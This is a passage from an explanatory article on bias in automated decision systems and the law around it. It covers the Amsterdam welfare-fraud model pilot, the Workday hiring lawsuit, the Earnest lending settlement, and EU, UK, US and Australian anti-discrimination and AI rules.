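On the same past applications, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. But parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong also widened. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes slightly too far in calling such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

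The city's chosen measure can also be equal for both groups even when honest applicants in one group are more likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose the labels in the table are correct and the model wrongly flagged exactly 14% of all applicants in each group. Only 40% of the non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating, so 35% of those honest applicants would be flagged, compared with 26% of the honest Dutch applicants.

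From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications. This time a flag had consequences, because investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The bias had reversed, and the model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. Women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. Investigations increased, but their chance of finding a problem barely changed. The city shelved the project in November 2023.

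The increase in investigations probably came from distribution shift. A hypothetical model flags 50% of the applications worth investigating and 30% of the rest. If half of all applications are worth investigating, as in the training data, about 38% of its flags are wrong. If only 7% of applications are worth investigating, about 89% of its flags are wrong. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of needless investigations.

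The reversal is harder to explain. Reweighting may have overcorrected, the applicants may have changed, or three months of results may have been too few to rule out chance. Lighthouse Reports had only totals for each group, because data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures. The pilot does show that a gap can close on old applications and reopen on new ones, which Amsterdam learned only because it kept measuring.

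### The Workday lawsuit and a lending settlement

Workday sells recruitment software to thousands of employers. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in a US federal court. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's systems and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours, according to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, a 2026 article from Dayton's BIN 1340. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and so reproduces the biases of past hiring. That would be much the same fault as in one account of the Amazon tool. Workday denies the allegation and says that its software assesses qualifications and its customers make the decisions.

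The court has ruled on several legal questions but not on whether the software discriminates. It rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate but let the claim of disparate impact go ahead. In May 2025, it provisionally allowed people aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that in June 2026 the court refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters in the state.

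In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked to sue on behalf of much larger groups defined by race, sex, age and disability. Workday filed its opposition on November 10 and also asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings. The company argues that:

- there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined
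- two different companies built the three disputed features with different data, and each employer chooses whether to switch them on
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the records contain no ages, and offered no opinion on what caused the rejections
- applicants describe the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not

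The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. If Workday wins the second, the 15,000 people would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

Workday's last argument is weaker than it sounds. Nearly all the people who join a lawsuit have been turned down, so their accounts can't be used to tell whether the AI raised the rejection rate. Mobley's record doesn't prove much either. Employers using Workday made about 27 million offers for 356 million applications in 2024, or one for every 13. An applicant with that chance each time would almost never be rejected 100 times in a row, but one with a 2% chance would be about 13% of the time, and many ordinary applicants for competitive jobs may have odds like that. The scores themselves would be better evidence, as would a comparison of who got through at the same employer before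 and after it switched a feature on. The missing ages would still make the age claim hard to test.

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general, without a court ruling on her claims. She alleged that Earnest's software used the average default rate at an applicant's college, that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that the company had not tested its models for such effects.

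If it was, the default rates may have been accurate, because graduates of a college where many students are poor may default more often. The disadvantage would then be societal bias, passed on through a proxy variable. A creditworthy graduate of that college would still be penalized because other graduates defaulted.

### When an accurate model is unlawful

Discrimination law doesn't distinguish between algorithmic and societal bias. If a model uses a protected attribute directly, accuracy is often no defence. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles pension scheme that charged women more because women live longer on average. The justices accepted the statistic but found the scheme unlawful because it treated each woman as an average member of her sex. In 2011, the EU's Court of Justice similarly struck down the exemption that let insurers charge men and women different prices.

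A model can discriminate indirectly even if it leaves out the protected attribute. Claimants have to show that a rule or practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, but in the UK they don't have to show why. The UK Supreme Court ruled this way in 2017, in a case where older and ethnic minority civil servants had passed a promotion test less often than others and nobody knew the reason. The ruling helps claimants in AI cases because, for many systems, even the developers can't explain why a group is at a disadvantage.

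The cause of a disadvantage matters when the organisation tries to justify it. A bank may legitimately want to avoid loans that people can't repay. A model that is wrong about young people serves this aim poorly, so algorithmic bias is hard to defend once somebody has pointed it out. The bank has a stronger case if the model is right about them, but the claimant can still reply that a different model would do the job with less harm, or that the bank is predicting the wrong thing. For example, the hospital algorithm predicted cost accurately, but training it to predict illness instead greatly increased the share of Black patients it selected.

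| | What can justify an indirect disadvantage | Different thresholds for different groups |
|---|---|---|
| EU | A legitimate aim, pursued by appropriate and necessary means | Generally direct discrimination, with narrow exceptions for positive action |
| UK | A proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim | Much the same, though an employer can sometimes justify differences by age |
| US, in employment | Business necessity, unless the employer refuses a less discriminatory alternative | Banned for race, colour, religion, sex and national origin |
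| Australia | The rule is reasonable in the circumstances | Possible as a special measure to achieve equality |

The right-hand column reflects two ideas of equality, which Lattimore and colleagues call formal and substantive. Formal equality means treating everyone the same way. Substantive equality means also addressing the historical and structural disadvantages that keep people from taking part on equal terms, which can require treating people differently. Setting a lower threshold for a disadvantaged group promotes substantive equality but breaches formal equality.

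US employment law is the strictest on favouring under-represented groups. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs because of race or sex. The EU Court of Justice rejected an automatic preference for equally qualified women in 1995, then accepted a preference in 1997 on condition that the employer also considered each man individually. UK employers may favour a candidate from an under-represented group over an equally qualified one. The simulated electricity company's lower threshold for Indigenous applicants might be lawful in Australia, but a similar threshold in US hiring would not be.

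Correcting a label or adding a missing feature carries less legal risk, because the organisation then applies the same rule to everybody. The risk of Amsterdam's reweighting is somewhere in between, because the city used nationality to build the model but not to score applicants, and courts have said little about whether this counts as treating people differently. The legally safest remedies therefore mostly address algorithmic bias. Organisations that want to offset societal bias have fewer options, and these vary more by country.

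### European duties on data and testing

Discrimination law usually applies after someone has been harmed. The EU's AI Act sets duties in advance for "high-risk" systems, which include those that sort job applicants, score people's creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. Article 10 requires their training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the groups of people on whom the system is intended to be used, and the place and setting of that use. Providers must also look for gaps in the data, examine it for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

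Following these duties would have exposed much of what went wrong in Rotterdam. The dataset was unrepresentative because it included 52 young people where 880 were expected, and its rate of rule-breaking was 50%, compared with 21% in the city. Article 10 is less clear about a group that makes up the same small share of the population and the data. "Sufficiently representative" could mean proportionate or large enough to learn from, and only the second reading helps such a group. Article 10 also does not specify what a provider should do when accurate data contains a real inequality.

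A provider can't check for racial bias without knowing people's race, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. Race, health, religion and sexual orientation are among the "special categories" of data. (Sex, age and nationality are not.) A new Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use special-category data to find and correct bias where this is strictly necessary. According to the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must meet these conditions, among others:

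- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- the provider secures the data, restricts and documents access to it, and limits its reuse
- nobody else receives the data or has access to it
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends
- the provider records why it needed the data

Article 4a replaced a similar rule that covered only providers of high-risk systems. It also covers organisations that use such systems, and providers and users of other AI. It permits these organisations to check for bias but does not require it. The official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), justifies the extension on the grounds that users can also cause bias, and that scoring tools for permits and licences can exclude groups from public services. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital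 Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the European Commission wanted to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but lawmakers restored the stricter wording.

Two of the conditions may hinder good testing. If a company deletes its data on race after correcting a bias, it has to collect new data to check whether the bias has returned, as it did in another form in Amsterdam. The ban on sharing the data also makes independent audits harder. Auditors may have to write tests for the system's owner to run on its own records, as Lighthouse Reports did, and then trust the totals the owner sends back.

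The high-risk duties have not started because amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems for purposes such as hiring and credit must comply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, and AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Companies can already rely on Article 4a while they prepare.

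The UK has no equivalent of Article 10, but public bodies there have a duty to consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by never checking whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. UK data protection law also lets organisations use some sensitive data to monitor equality of treatment. Australia relies on its general discrimination statutes. As of March 2024, it had no AI-specific law on racial discrimination, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Thematic Report on Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Racial Discrimination* (2024). The Commission also warned that people can hardly challenge a risk score if they can't find out how it works.

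### The US federal retreat and the states

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints of job discrimination, moved to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact. In November, the federal consumer finance regulator proposed dropping it from the rules on equal credit. In December, the Justice Department removed it from its civil rights rules for organisations that receive federal money.

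Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the president's order did not repeal any statute. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, as the Workday plaintiffs are doing, but they have to find lawyers, pay experts and obtain data that a federal investigator could have demanded.

Supporters of the retreat argue that a gap in outcomes doesn't prove wrongdoing, and that employers who fear being sued over a gap will start hiring by race to close it, which would itself be discrimination. Their argument is strongest when a model is accurate and the inequality is outside the employer's control. Opponents reply that the law never required equal outcomes, since an employer can defend any practice the job requires. They also point out that prejudice is easy to hide and hard to prove.

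For faulty training data, the opponents have the better case. Nobody in Rotterdam seems to have decided to leave young people out, and the team at Amazon did not intend to penalise women's colleges. A law that covers only intentional discrimination would miss both cases. The judge in the Workday case rejected the claim of intent, so without disparate impact much of the federal suit would be over. The worry about racial balancing does not apply in the same way to a model that is wrong about a group, because correcting the error makes selection more accurate and needs no quota.

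State law now matters more, and it varies between states. Massachusetts used its own powers to reach the Earnest settlement three months after the president's order. Illinois has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Californian rules in force since October 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated decisions, and make an employer's testing for bias, or lack of it, relevant to a claim. Since October 2026, employers in Connecticut have been unable to defend themselves by blaming the AI, which Mills calls the strictest such rule in any state. By contrast, under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate.

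New York City has required annual bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, with penalties of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. Enforcement has been light. The city's consumer department reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared to break the rules, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

The audit compares the rate at which a tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group with the rate for the group selected most often. It does not cover age or disability. Like any comparison of selection rates, it also can't show whether a group's rate is lower because fewer of its members are qualified or because the tool rejects qualified people.
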